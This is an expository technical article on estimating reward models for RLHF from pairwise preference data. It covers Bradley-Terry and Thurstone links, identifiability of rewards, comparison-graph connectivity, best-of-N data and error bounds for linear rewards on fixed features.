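# Learning reward models from preference data with fixed or learned representations

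## Reward models, feature maps and the two link functions

A reward model is a function that assigns a single number to a piece of text, usually a language model's response to a prompt, so that responses people like better get higher numbers. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Because nobody knows how to write such a function by hand, developers estimate it from comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

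Statisticians have studied paired comparisons for decades, mostly assuming that the features that describe each item are fixed in advance. In a large neural reward model, the features change during the same training run that produces the score, and this causes much of the subject's difficulty.

### Comparisons, rewards and features

A preference dataset is a list of records, each with a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label for the response that the rater preferred. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology and offers a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. The label shows that the rater preferred the polite response, but not by how much or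 why.

It helps to write the reward in two parts:

r(x, y) = g(φ(x, y))

The feature map φ, also called the representation, turns a prompt and response into a vector of numbers, and the head g turns that vector into the reward. Suppose, for example, that φ has two coordinates, accuracy a (the share of the response's factual claims that are correct) and length ℓ (in hundreds of words). Let the head be linear, with r = 2a − 0.5ℓ. A 200-word response with no errors scores 2 − 1 = 1, and one of the same length with half its claims wrong scores 1 − 1 = 0.

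Reward models use features because preference datasets usually have too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast these datasets with public leaderboards that rank chatbots from user votes. One such leaderboard had 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, so each model played over 26,000 matches on average and its score was easy to estimate. A preference dataset for reward modelling typically has N/2 comparisons for N responses, so each response appears once. Separate scores also can't be extended to responses that haven't been written yet. With features, a comparison between two responses provides information about every other response with similar features.

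### From rewards to choices

Raters are inconsistent, so the reward has to predict a probability of choice. In the Bradley-Terry model, with r₁ and r₂ for the rewards of the two responses,

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.731, and a difference of 3 gives 0.953. So the fully accurate response in the example beats the half-accurate one about 73 times in 100. The Thurstone model has the same structure but uses the normal curve, so the probability that y₁ wins is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below r₁ − r₂.

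Both models can be read as random-utility models, which economists use for consumer choice. The rater perceives r₁ + ε₁ and r₂ + ε₂, where the ε terms are noise, and picks the response with the larger value. Response y₁ wins when ε₂ − ε₁ is smaller than r₁ − r₂, so the probability of choosing it is the cumulative distribution function of ε₂ − ε₁ evaluated at r₁ − r₂. If the two noise terms are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that arises as the limit for the largest of many draws), their difference follows the logistic distribution and the result is the Bradley-Terry model. Normal noise gives the Thurstone model. Sun and colleagues treat the noise as the bias of individual annotators. Each annotator would always answer the same way, and the randomness comes from which annotator is assigned the pair. The noise could equally come from one annotator's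 inconsistent judgement, and a single label per pair is not enough to distinguish the two.

The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models give similar probabilities once they are put on the same scale, except when the reward difference is large. In their standard forms, a reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 0.731 probability of winning under Bradley-Terry and 0.841 under Thurstone. Most of that gap comes from the scale of the noise, which has a standard deviation of about 1.81 for the logistic and 1 for the standard normal. Rescaling the normal noise to match lowers the Thurstone probability to 0.709. At a difference of 5, the worse response still wins about 0.7% of the time under Bradley-Terry but about 0.3% under the rescaled Thurstone model, so a single label favoring a much worse response has more influence on a Thurstone fit.

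Write Ψ for whichever curve converts the reward difference into a probability. The usual way to fit the reward is maximum likelihood, which for one record with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r means making this cross-entropy loss small:

loss = −log Ψ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

With the logistic curve, the loss is log(1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. In the example, using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.313 when the accurate response wins and 1.313 when it loses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes the same procedure as training the model to predict the log odds that a summary is better, since the reward difference equals the log odds under Bradley-Terry.

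Even the true reward does not bring this loss to zero. With a true difference of 1, the lowest average loss over many labels is 0.582, compared with 0.693 for a model that assigns probability 0.5 to each option in every pair. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) point out in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that the expected loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, plus a constant set by how unpredictable the raters are. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they agree. Training on preferences therefore fits choice probabilities and produces a good reward only as a by-product.

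### Frozen and trained backbones

A modern reward model gets its features from a pretrained language model, rather than taking ready-made inputs such as accuracy and length. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the default construction. A developer feeds the prompt and response together into the pretrained model (the backbone), then passes the hidden state at the last token through a small linear layer with one output. In the notation of *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025), the reward is a linear projection of the last-layer embedding e(x, y). The embedding corresponds to φ and the projection to g.

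The best-known instance is InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team started from a version of GPT-3 that they had already fine-tuned on demonstrations, removed the final layer that produces word predictions, and trained the rest to output a scalar. They used a model with 6 billion parameters, partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable. Labellers ranked 4 to 9 responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted within a single pass because each response appeared in several separate updates. Keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same batch prevented this.

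Theorists usually study a simpler case. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, take the reward to be θ·φ(x, y), where φ is known and fixed and only the weight vector θ has to be learned. They motivate φ as a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. They say in a footnote that InstructGPT could also train φ during reward learning, but they fix it to simplify the analysis. Fixing φ makes the cross-entropy loss convex in θ and reduces the problem to logistic regression on differences between feature vectors, with one weight per hidden unit. If φ is trained as well, billions of parameters change, the loss is no longer convex, and the feature vectors themselves depend on the labels. Zhu and colleagues list valid confidence bounds for a slowly changing φ among their open problems.

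The division between φ and g is partly a matter of definition. Sun and colleagues learn a multilayer network on top of a fixed embedding. One can call this a fixed representation with a flexible head, or a learned representation if φ includes the network's inner layers. The useful convention is to call features fixed when the preference labels cannot change them. By that convention, Sun and colleagues use fixed features, even though their reward function can take almost any smooth shape.

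### Two functions called the link

The word "link" has two meanings in this literature, and confusing them makes results look contradictory. The preference link Ψ maps the difference in reward between two responses to the probability of preferring the first. It must be increasing, as the logistic function is, and it must satisfy Ψ(t) + Ψ(−t) = 1 because exactly one of the two responses is preferred.

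The reward link σ* sits one step earlier. It takes a hidden one-dimensional feature z of a single response and returns that response's reward. Suppose z measures how far a response overshoots or undershoots the length that the question calls for, and raters dislike both. Then σ*(z) = −z² is a plausible reward link. It rises and then falls, which a preference link can never do. Chained together, the two give

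P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Ψ(σ*(z₁) − σ*(z₂))

If one response has the right length (z = 0) and another overshoots by one unit (z = 1), their rewards differ by 1 and the first wins with probability 0.731. If one response overshoots by one unit and the other undershoots by one unit, each wins with probability 0.5, though their hidden features differ. In the linear example, z is the weighted sum 2a − 0.5ℓ and the reward link is the identity, which is why authors who work with linear rewards seldom mention the link.

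Changing the preference link affects how confident the predictions are but not which response in each pair is better, whereas changing the reward link can reverse which response is better. The notation can also be confusing, because many papers write σ for the logistic function, which is unrelated to σ*, and Sun and colleagues use Ψ for their embedding.

Two questions now sort most of the theory: whether the labels can change the features, and whether the analyst knows the preference link.

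| | Preference link known | Preference link unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Features fixed** | Only the head is open. Zhu and colleagues make it linear; Sun and colleagues let it be a neural network. | The head and the shape of Ψ are both open. |
| **Features learned** | The feature map and the head are open. InstructGPT belongs here, with Ψ taken to be logistic. | The feature map, the head and Ψ are all open. |

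Where the table lists Ψ as known, it is often only assumed. For example, no one established that InstructGPT's labellers chose with logistic noise. Dumoulin and colleagues treat the right model of annotator behaviour as an empirical question, and they show that a mismatch between how annotators choose and how the reward model assumes they choose can produce badly tuned policies. A policy is any rule for producing responses, such as the language model under training. Some statistical methods estimate Ψ from the data, but they need more comparisons.

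### Three measures of error

Results about reward learning are hard to compare because papers use different measures of error. Parameter error is the distance between the estimated weights and the true ones, ‖θ̂ − θ*‖. Many theorems bound a weighted version, √((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*)), where Σ is the difference covariance, the average over compared pairs of the outer product of each pair's feature difference with itself. Although it is defined on the weights, this weighted error equals the root-mean-square error in predicted reward differences on the pairs in the data.

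The error in predicted choice probabilities measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Sun and colleagues use KL divergence with a cap on the logarithm, since one confident wrong prediction could otherwise make the measure infinite. Practitioners more often report accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. Ouyang and colleagues found an accuracy of 72.4% on labellers whose judgements were in the training data and 69.6% on labellers left out of it. Even the true reward would not reach 100%, because labellers' choices are noisy. If every pair had a true reward difference of 1, it would get only 73.1%. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and labellers judged independently, that rate would correspond to a reward difference of about 1.6.

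The value gap, which a user of the system would notice, is the true reward lost by following the policy derived from the estimated reward instead of a target policy, usually the best one. Theorists often assume the derived policy is greedy, meaning it always returns the response with the highest estimated reward.

For a linear reward, a bound on the parameter error implies a bound on the reward error, but not generally the reverse. If no feature vector is longer than L and the unweighted parameter error is ε, then every estimated reward is within Lε of the truth. The greedy policy loses at most 2Lε, and since the slope of the logistic curve is never above 1/4, no predicted probability is off by more than Lε/2. These bounds grow with L, so a small parameter error can still produce a large reward error. For example, if length is measured in hundreds of words, an error of 0.1 in its weight changes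 the estimated reward of a 5,000-word response by 5.

The reverse inferences fail. Suppose raters only compared responses of equal length. An estimate of 2a + 0.5ℓ, which has the wrong sign on length, then predicts every choice probability in the data exactly, and its Σ-weighted error is zero. But if the greedy policy must choose between a 200-word response that is 90% accurate and an 800-word response that is 80% accurate, it picks the longer one, because the estimated rewards are 2.8 and 5.6. The true rewards are 0.8 and −2.4, a value gap of 3.2.

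Zhu and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen when the data cover every relevant feature but do so very unevenly. Their example has four actions with feature vectors (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), omitting a third coordinate that is always zero, and true weights of −1 and 0.1. The fourth action is best, with a reward of 0.1. All but one of the n comparisons are between the first and second actions, which gives information only about the second weight. The remaining comparison is between the second and third actions, and the worse action wins it with probability 0.269. When it does, maximum likelihood makes the first weight positive, and the greedy policy picks one of the two bad actions and loses at least 1. As n grows, the Σ-weighted error still shrinks towards zero because the single comparison has less and less weight in Σ. However, the expected value gap stays at or above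 0.1 for every n greater than 1. Simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons showed the same pattern.

A reward model can also have a small value gap and still predict preferences poorly. Multiplying every weight by ten does not change the greedy policy, so the value gap is zero, but the model now gives a probability of 0.99995 where the true one is 0.731. Sun and colleagues conclude that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true reward selects the same best response. This is true for greedy selection, but correct ranking is not enough for ordinary RLHF, in which a penalty keeps the trained model close to a reference model. Zeng and colleagues show that the optimal policy there weights each response by its reference probability times exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Multiplying the reward by ten therefore has the same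 effect as dividing β by ten.

Parameter error is of little use once the features are learned, because very different parameters can give the same reward. For example, doubling every coordinate of φ and halving every weight in the head leaves the reward unchanged. Models with trained backbones are better compared by their predicted probabilities or by the policies that result from them.

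## What comparisons can determine about a reward

Suppose that raters labelled every pair in a preference dataset so many times that the choice probabilities became known exactly. Whatever these probabilities determine about the reward is identifiable, and more labels on the same pairs cannot reveal the rest. If the preference link Ψ is also known, inverting it turns the probability p that raters prefer y₁ to y₂ into a reward difference:

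r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = Ψ⁻¹(p)

For the logistic link, Ψ⁻¹(p) is the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The labels depend on the reward only through differences in its values, so they do not determine its absolute level. Without a known link, they would not determine the scale of those differences either.

### A free constant for each prompt

Adding any function of the prompt, c(x), to a reward r(x, y) leaves every choice probability unchanged, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and c(x) cancels. A developer could add 50 to the score of every reply about late assignments and subtract 50 from every reply about cooking, and no preference dataset of the usual kind would show the change. A trained reward model's scores still include some value of c(x), but that value comes from the model's architecture and starting weights rather than from the labels, so raw scores on different prompts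 are not comparable.

Comparisons across prompts would remove most of this freedom. Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend easily to raters who compare responses to different prompts. Each such comparison reveals r(x, y) − r(x′, y′), which fixes c(x) − c(x′). If the comparisons link all the prompts, only one constant for the whole dataset remains free. But a rater who prefers a good recipe to a good apology email may just care more about food, and the fitted reward would then include the appeal of the topic as well as the quality of the answer.

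### Directions that linear rewards leave open

For a linear reward θ·φ(x, y) with a known feature map φ, let δ = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) be the feature difference within a pair. The probability that y₁ wins is Ψ(θ·δ). Changing the weights from θ to θ + v changes the argument of Ψ by v·δ. Because Ψ is strictly increasing, the probability stays the same only if v·δ = 0. The comparisons therefore fail to determine the weights along a direction v exactly when v is orthogonal to the feature difference of every compared pair.

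The difference covariance Σ, the average of δδᵀ over compared pairs, contains all of this information. For any v,

vᵀΣv = average of (v·δ)²

and this is zero only if v·δ is zero in every pair. The open directions are thus the null space of Σ, the set of vectors that Σ maps to zero. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, has a difference of zero in every pair, so its weight is always open. This is the linear version of the free constant c(x).

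This is why, in the running example (true weights 2 on accuracy and −0.5 on length), pairs matched on length could not rule out a length weight with the wrong sign. Every feature difference in those pairs has the form (Δa, 0), which is orthogonal to v = (0, 1).

Even when length varies, comparisons cannot determine both weights if length always changes in fixed proportion to accuracy. Suppose that in every pair the longer response has 100 more words and is 0.1 more accurate, so δ = (0.1, 1) up to sign. The comparisons then determine only the combination 0.1 × 2 + 1 × (−0.5) = −0.3. Weights of −3 on accuracy and 0 on length also give −0.3, so a reward that penalises accuracy fits the labels equally well. To determine both weights, the dataset needs at least two feature differences that are not multiples of each other.

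Even when preference data do not identify the weights, they determine the reward difference between two new responses whenever the responses' feature difference is a linear combination of feature differences already in the data. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them reveals only the second weight, which is the difference between their rewards. Each action's reward also depends on the first weight, so it remains unknown. Their cautious method for choosing a policy therefore subtracts a reference feature vector from every action's features before it measures uncertainty. Without that step, the uncertainty about a single action's reward could be arbitrarily large, even though this uncertainty does not affect which action is better.

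A small penalty on the size of the weights makes the estimate unique without adding any information. When the responses in each pair are matched on length, the penalty sets the length weight to zero, so that value comes from a modelling choice rather than from the raters.

### Weights that sum to zero

Zhu and colleagues make the weights identifiable by assuming that the true weights sum to zero. This suits one-hot features, where each item has its own coordinate, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others. The weight vector is then a list of separate scores. Every feature difference has one entry of 1 and one of −1, so it is orthogonal to the all-ones vector, and adding the same number to every score does not change any difference in reward. If the comparisons link all the items, this shift is the only ambiguity, and requiring the scores to sum to zero removes it.

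For general features, the sum-to-zero constraint can fail in two ways. First, it can exclude the true weights. In the running example these sum to 1.5, and with pairs matched on length the constraint would force weights of 2 and −2, a length penalty four times too large. Second, it can fail to determine the weights uniquely. If a third feature, the number of bullet points, is added and the pairs are matched on that as well, the vector (0, 1, −1) is orthogonal to every feature difference and its entries sum to zero, so the constraint still allows weight to move from bullet points to length. The constraint yields unique weights only if no non-zero vector in the null space of Σ has entries that sum to zero, and those weights are correct only if the true weights satisfy the constraint.

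Assuming that the weights sum to zero is harmless if we append a feature that is always zero, since its weight can take whatever value balances the sum. In Zhu and colleagues' four-action example, the third coordinate is always zero, so giving it a weight of 0.9 offsets the other weights of −1 and 0.1. The constraint then doesn't restrict the other weights, so it doesn't help identify them.

### Separate scores and the comparison graph

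When each item has a separate score, identifiability depends on the graph that has a node for each item and an edge between any two items that raters compared. If the graph is connected, adding the reward differences along a path gives the difference between any two items, so only a common constant remains free. If the graph has several components, each has its own free constant. Ordinary preference data have at least one component per prompt, which is why the prompt-dependent constant c(x) remains free.

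If the comparison graph is connected, unlimited labels determine the score differences, but with finitely many labels the maximum likelihood estimate may not exist. Suppose A beats B once, B beats C once, and there are no other comparisons. Raising A's score and lowering C's always improves the fit, so no finite scores are best. If C also beats A once, each item has one win and one loss, and the best fit gives all three the same score.

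In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford Jr showed that the estimate exists and is unique, up to a constant added to every score, if and only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. In such a chain, each item has won at least one comparison with the next. Equivalently, however the items are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) extends the result to any linear constraint on the scores whose coefficients do not sum to zero. Setting one item's score to zero therefore fixes the constant, as does making all the scores sum to zero. Requiring two items to have equal scores does not, because adding a constant to every score preserves the equality.

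When Ford's condition fails, some fitted probabilities can be exactly 0 or 1, as Butler and Whelan point out in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) reports the same problem for the Thurstone model and describes a fix by Conner and Grant, who add a small fraction of a win in each direction to every pair of items. This guarantees a finite answer, but if raters never compared any item in one group with any item in another, the added wins alone determine the gap between the groups.

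The condition is also hard to use for planning, because nobody can check it before collecting the labels. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) instead looks for properties of the graph and the true scores that make the condition hold with high probability. Earlier results of this type required enough comparisons and a limited spread of true scores, since an item that almost always wins may never lose a comparison, which would violate the condition.

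Reward-model data are far from meeting this condition. When each response appears in only one comparison, the graph consists of isolated pairs, each with a single winner. Shared features connect the responses, but a flexible model that ranks every training pair correctly can still keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its rewards. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by capping the length of the weight vector.

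### When no reward explains the choices

So far a true reward has generated the labels through a known link. Real raters may not behave this way. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the records alone. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a record has prompt x, chosen response y and rejected response y′. Their conditional preference distribution is

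ω(y preferred to y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y))

or in words, among records that compare these two responses, the share in which y is the chosen one. It exists whether or not raters have a reward in mind.

The Bradley-Terry model can represent ω if and only if there is a positive function h such that P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′) for every compared pair. The reward is then log h. This condition requires odds to multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 4 to 1. No reward can represent the preferences of raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

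Pukdee and colleagues prove that the condition holds whenever the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws given the prompt, the chosen one from a distribution p₊ and the rejected one from p₋. The reward is then a log density ratio:

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x))

Suppose response A makes up 6% of the chosen responses to a prompt and 2% of the rejected ones, while B makes up 3% of each. A's reward is log 3 ≈ 1.1 and B's is 0, so A beats B with probability 0.75. If a developer takes chosen responses from a strong model and rejected ones from a weak model, the reward measures how much more often the strong model writes a given response, even when the difference comes from stylistic habits unrelated to quality. Preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model if the chosen and rejected responses are sampled independently. They can also fit it when the responses are not independent,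 but some independent process could then have produced the same preferences. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may fit badly when someone edited the rejected response to produce the chosen one, because this strongly violates independence.

If no reward represents ω, training still produces a reward. The fitted model minimises the average KL divergence between ω and its own probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Statisticians call this a KL projection onto the Bradley-Terry family. This result follows from Dumoulin and colleagues' observation that the expected loss is a KL divergence plus a constant, and Pukdee and colleagues make the weighting explicit.

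The weighting matters because the same raters' preferences can produce different rewards, depending on how often the dataset compares each pair. Suppose raters prefer A to B with probability 0.731 and B to C with probability 0.731, but choose at random between A and C. No scores fit all three preferences, since the first two require A to score 2 higher than C and the third requires A and C to score the same. If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, the fitted model gives A a 0.65 chance of beating C. If it compares A with C only a tenth as often as the other pairs, that probability rises to 0.84. Both are above the true probability of 0.5.

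Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection on 16 synthetic items. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no reward could represent them, but kept the best-fitting reward the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in estimating that reward fell from about 0.25 to 0.07 on the altered preferences, much as it did on the originals. The average error in the predicted probabilities reached 0.028 on the original preferences, but only fell from 0.102 to 0.066 on the altered ones. The remaining error on the altered preferences came from the form of the model, so more comparisons would not have removed it.

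### Margin and connectivity

Between a determined reward difference and an undetermined one lie differences that the data determine only weakly. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a generalised notion of connectivity. Take two candidate rewards f and g, and let Q be the distribution of responses on which the model will be tested:

connectivity = smallest possible value of (average squared disagreement between f and g on the gaps in compared pairs) / (variance of f − g under Q, within prompts)

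Low connectivity means that two rewards can disagree substantially on the test responses while giving almost the same gaps on the compared pairs. When each response has a separate score and Q is uniform, connectivity is proportional to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, which is zero when the graph is disconnected. For linear rewards, it is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ after rescaling the features by their covariance under Q. Connectivity is zero if the compared pairs are matched on length but the test responses vary in length.

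The other quantity is the margin, the size of the true reward gap between two test responses. A model orders two responses correctly if its error in estimating their reward gap is smaller than the margin. For any threshold k, accuracy is therefore at least the share of test pairs with a margin of at least k, minus a term that is proportional to 1/(k² × connectivity) and shrinks with more data.

Connectivity is a worst case over all candidate rewards, so it is more useful for detecting possible problems than for predicting accuracy. In the synthetic experiments, rejected responses that were much too easy or much too hard to beat led to low connectivity and poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing rejected responses to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

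Pukdee and colleagues also trained linear heads on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested every head on prompts from UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, with labels from another reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
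| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but beats the two safety-focused datasets, which fits the idea that connectivity matters. Four datasets are weak evidence, though. PKU-SafeRLHF is lower than HH-RLHF on both measures and still scores slightly higher, though the difference is within the noise. UltraFeedback also has an advantage because its prompts match the test prompts.

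### Best-of-N data

Many developers build preference data by sampling N responses to a prompt and pairing the best, as the chosen response, with one of the others. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask what reward a model learns from such pairs if a hidden reward r* determines the best response without error.

They begin with a version in which the rejected response is a fresh draw from the same base distribution. The chosen and rejected responses are then independent, so the log density ratio applies. Let F(y) be the share of the base distribution with a hidden reward no higher than that of y. If each individual response is rare, the learned reward is approximately

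r(x, y) ≈ (N − 1) log F(y) + a constant for the prompt

This ranks responses in the same order as r* but spaces them differently. With N = 4, a response at the 90th percentile scores 3 × log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 1.8 above the median response, whether their hidden rewards differ by 0.1 or by 10. With N = 16, the gap is 8.8. The gap between two responses depends only on N and on the share of base responses that fall below each.

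Losing the spacing between rewards matters for RLHF with a KL penalty, where the optimal policy reweights the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β). If β = 1 and the reference model is also the base distribution, substituting the learned reward gives exactly the best-of-N distribution, which doesn't depend on how much better the best response was than the others.

In practice, developers usually reject either the worst candidate from the same batch or a random one. The response with the higher hidden reward then wins every comparison, so Ford's condition fails and an unrestricted model can increase its margins without limit. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the rewards are bounded and the class of candidate rewards is convex, the fitted reward still approaches the one fitted in the matching independent version as N grows. The mean squared difference between the two rewards' margins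 is at most a constant divided by N − 1 when the rejected response is random, and shrinks exponentially when it is the worst.

Increasing N widens the margins but concentrates the chosen responses near the top, so the data contain few comparisons between middling responses and connectivity falls. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce, and a smaller one when labels are cheap and generating responses is the main cost. All of this assumes that the judge never errs, but human raters do.

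### Ambiguity that changes the policy

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward into data, such as the full set of choice probabilities, and an application as a function g that turns a reward into a result, such as an optimal policy. The application tolerates the ambiguity if any two rewards with the same data also have the same result:

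f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The free constant c(x) passes this test for any policy that chooses among responses to one prompt. The greedy choice is unaffected, and under a KL penalty every response to the prompt gains the same factor exp(c(x)/β), which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. But c(x) fails the test for a developer who filters a dataset by deleting every response that scores below 2. The open weight on length fails even for a greedy policy, unless all the available responses have the same length. (Learned features bring further ambiguities, many of which leave the reward itself unchanged.)

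Skalse and colleagues also show that anything computed from an object leaves at least as much ambiguity about the reward as the object itself does. For example, if a developer keeps only the ranking of responses, no later processing can recover the reward differences needed to compute a KL-penalised policy.

Constant shifts can do more damage when a task has several steps. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, consider an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward turns the penalty into a bonus, so the best policy is to avoid the goal for ever. Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot reveal the change, because both totals rise by the same amount. This is another form of the running example's length problem, since a constant per step acts as a weight on length. The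 shift is harmless if every episode has the same number of steps, or if the reward model scores a whole response once. Knox and colleagues prove that the problem would disappear if people judged each segment by how far it falls short of optimal behaviour rather than by its total reward.

They also show that error-free raters can reveal less than noisy ones. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning some amount w. The gamble is better only if w is above 10. Raters who never err prefer winning to safety and safety to losing whether w is 9 or 11, so we cannot tell from their labels which action is better. Under the logistic link, we could identify w from how often raters mistakenly prefer the safe outcome to the win. But they would make this mistake about 123 times in a million if w is 9 and 17 times in a million if it is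 11, so telling the two apart would take tens of thousands of labels.

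## Linear rewards on fixed features with a known preference link

The best-understood case of reward learning assumes a fixed feature map φ, a linear reward θ·φ(x, y) and a logistic preference link Ψ. The learner then has to estimate only d weights, one per feature, from the labels. The theory for this case gives explicit error rates and shows why a small estimation error does not guarantee a good policy.

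### Logistic regression on feature differences

Let t be 1 if the rater preferred y₁ and 0 otherwise. The model is P(t = 1) = Ψ(θ·δ), where δ is again the feature difference within a pair. This is logistic regression with δ as the input. The maximum likelihood weights minimise ℓ(θ), the average cross-entropy loss over the records.

Unlike most logistic regressions, this one has no intercept. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of δ and flips the label, so a model without an intercept gives the same answer in either order. An intercept would represent a tendency to prefer whichever response came first.

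### Deriving the error bound

Suppose every feature vector has length at most L, and the true wethe weights θ* and every candidate weight vector have length at most B. Rewards then lie between −LB and LB, so two rewards differ by at most M = 2LB. Assume the compared pairs are fixed, so only the labels are random, and the difference covariance Σ is invertible. Let u = θ̂ − θ* be the error in the weights. Its Σ-weighted length, ‖u‖_Σ = √(uᵀΣu), is the root-mean-square error in reward differences on the compared pairs.

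The derivation starts with the curvature of the loss. The matrix of second derivatives of ℓ is the average of p(1 − p)δδᵀ, where p is the predicted probability for each pair. At a reward difference of s,

p(1 − p) = 1 / (2 + exp(s) + exp(−s))

This equals 0.25 at s = 0 and falls as the difference grows in either direction. Since no difference exceeds M, it never drops below

γ = 1 / (2 + exp(M) + exp(−M))

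The loss is therefore convex, and its curvature along u is at least γ‖u‖²_Σ.

Now move in a straight line from θ* to θ̂. The slope of the loss at θ̂ cannot be positive, because θ̂ is the minimum and a positive slope would mean that stepping back towards θ* lowers the loss. The curvature raises the slope by at least γ‖u‖²_Σ along the way. So the slope at θ* must have been at most −γ‖u‖²_Σ. Writing g for the gradient at θ*,

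γ‖u‖²_Σ ≤ −g·u ≤ ‖g‖_{Σ⁻¹} ‖u‖_Σ

where the last step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and ‖g‖_{Σ⁻¹} = √(gᵀΣ⁻¹g). Dividing by ‖u‖_Σ gives ‖u‖_Σ ≤ ‖g‖_{Σ⁻¹} / γ.

What remains is to show that the gradient at the true weights is small. It is minus the average of (t − p*)δ, where p* is the true choice probability, so it consists entirely of label noise. Each term has mean zero, and the variance of a label is at most 1/4. The average of δᵀΣ⁻¹δ over the compared pairs is exactly d, whatever the pairs are, because Σ is itself the average of δδᵀ. The expected value of ‖g‖²_{Σ⁻¹} is therefore at most d/(4n), and

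root-mean-square value of ‖u‖_Σ ≤ (1/(2γ)) √(d/n)

Zhu and colleagues prove a version that holds with high probability, using a concentration inequality for sums of independent bounded terms. With probability at least 1 − η,

‖u‖_Σ ≤ (C/γ) √((d + log(1/η))/n)

for a universal constant C that they do not specify. If Σ is not invertible, they replace it with Σ + λI for a small positive λ, at the cost of an extra term λB² under the square root. Their statement of the result defines γ with LB where the formula above has 2LB, but their proof uses 2LB, which is correct because two rewards in a range from −LB to LB can be 2LB apart.

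The factor 1/γ grows exponentially with the range of rewards, from 5.1 at M = 1 to 57 at M = 4 and about 22,000 at M = 10. Some of that growth comes from the proof, which uses the lowest possible curvature for every pair. If most compared responses are close in quality, most of the data have a curvature near 0.25. But some of the growth is unavoidable. When one response is better by 10, the worse one wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, so an ordinary dataset is too small to tell a difference of 10 from one of 8. When raters compare whole trajectories of H steps, the largest difference is H times as large, so 1/γ grows exponentially in H.

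### A worked example

Take d = 4,096, the width of the hidden layers in Llama-3.1-8B, and n = 50,000 labelled pairs. Then √(d/n) = 0.286. The failure probability hardly matters at this size, since going from η = 0.5 to η = 0.001 adds about 6 to a d of 4,096. The reward range matters much more:

| Largest reward difference M | 1/(2γ) | Bound on the root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.73 |
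| 2 | 4.8 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 28 | 8.1 |
| 6 | 203 | 58 |

A model that gives every response a reward of zero has an error of at most M. The bound is smaller than M when M is 1 or 2, but it is too loose to be useful when M is 4 or more.

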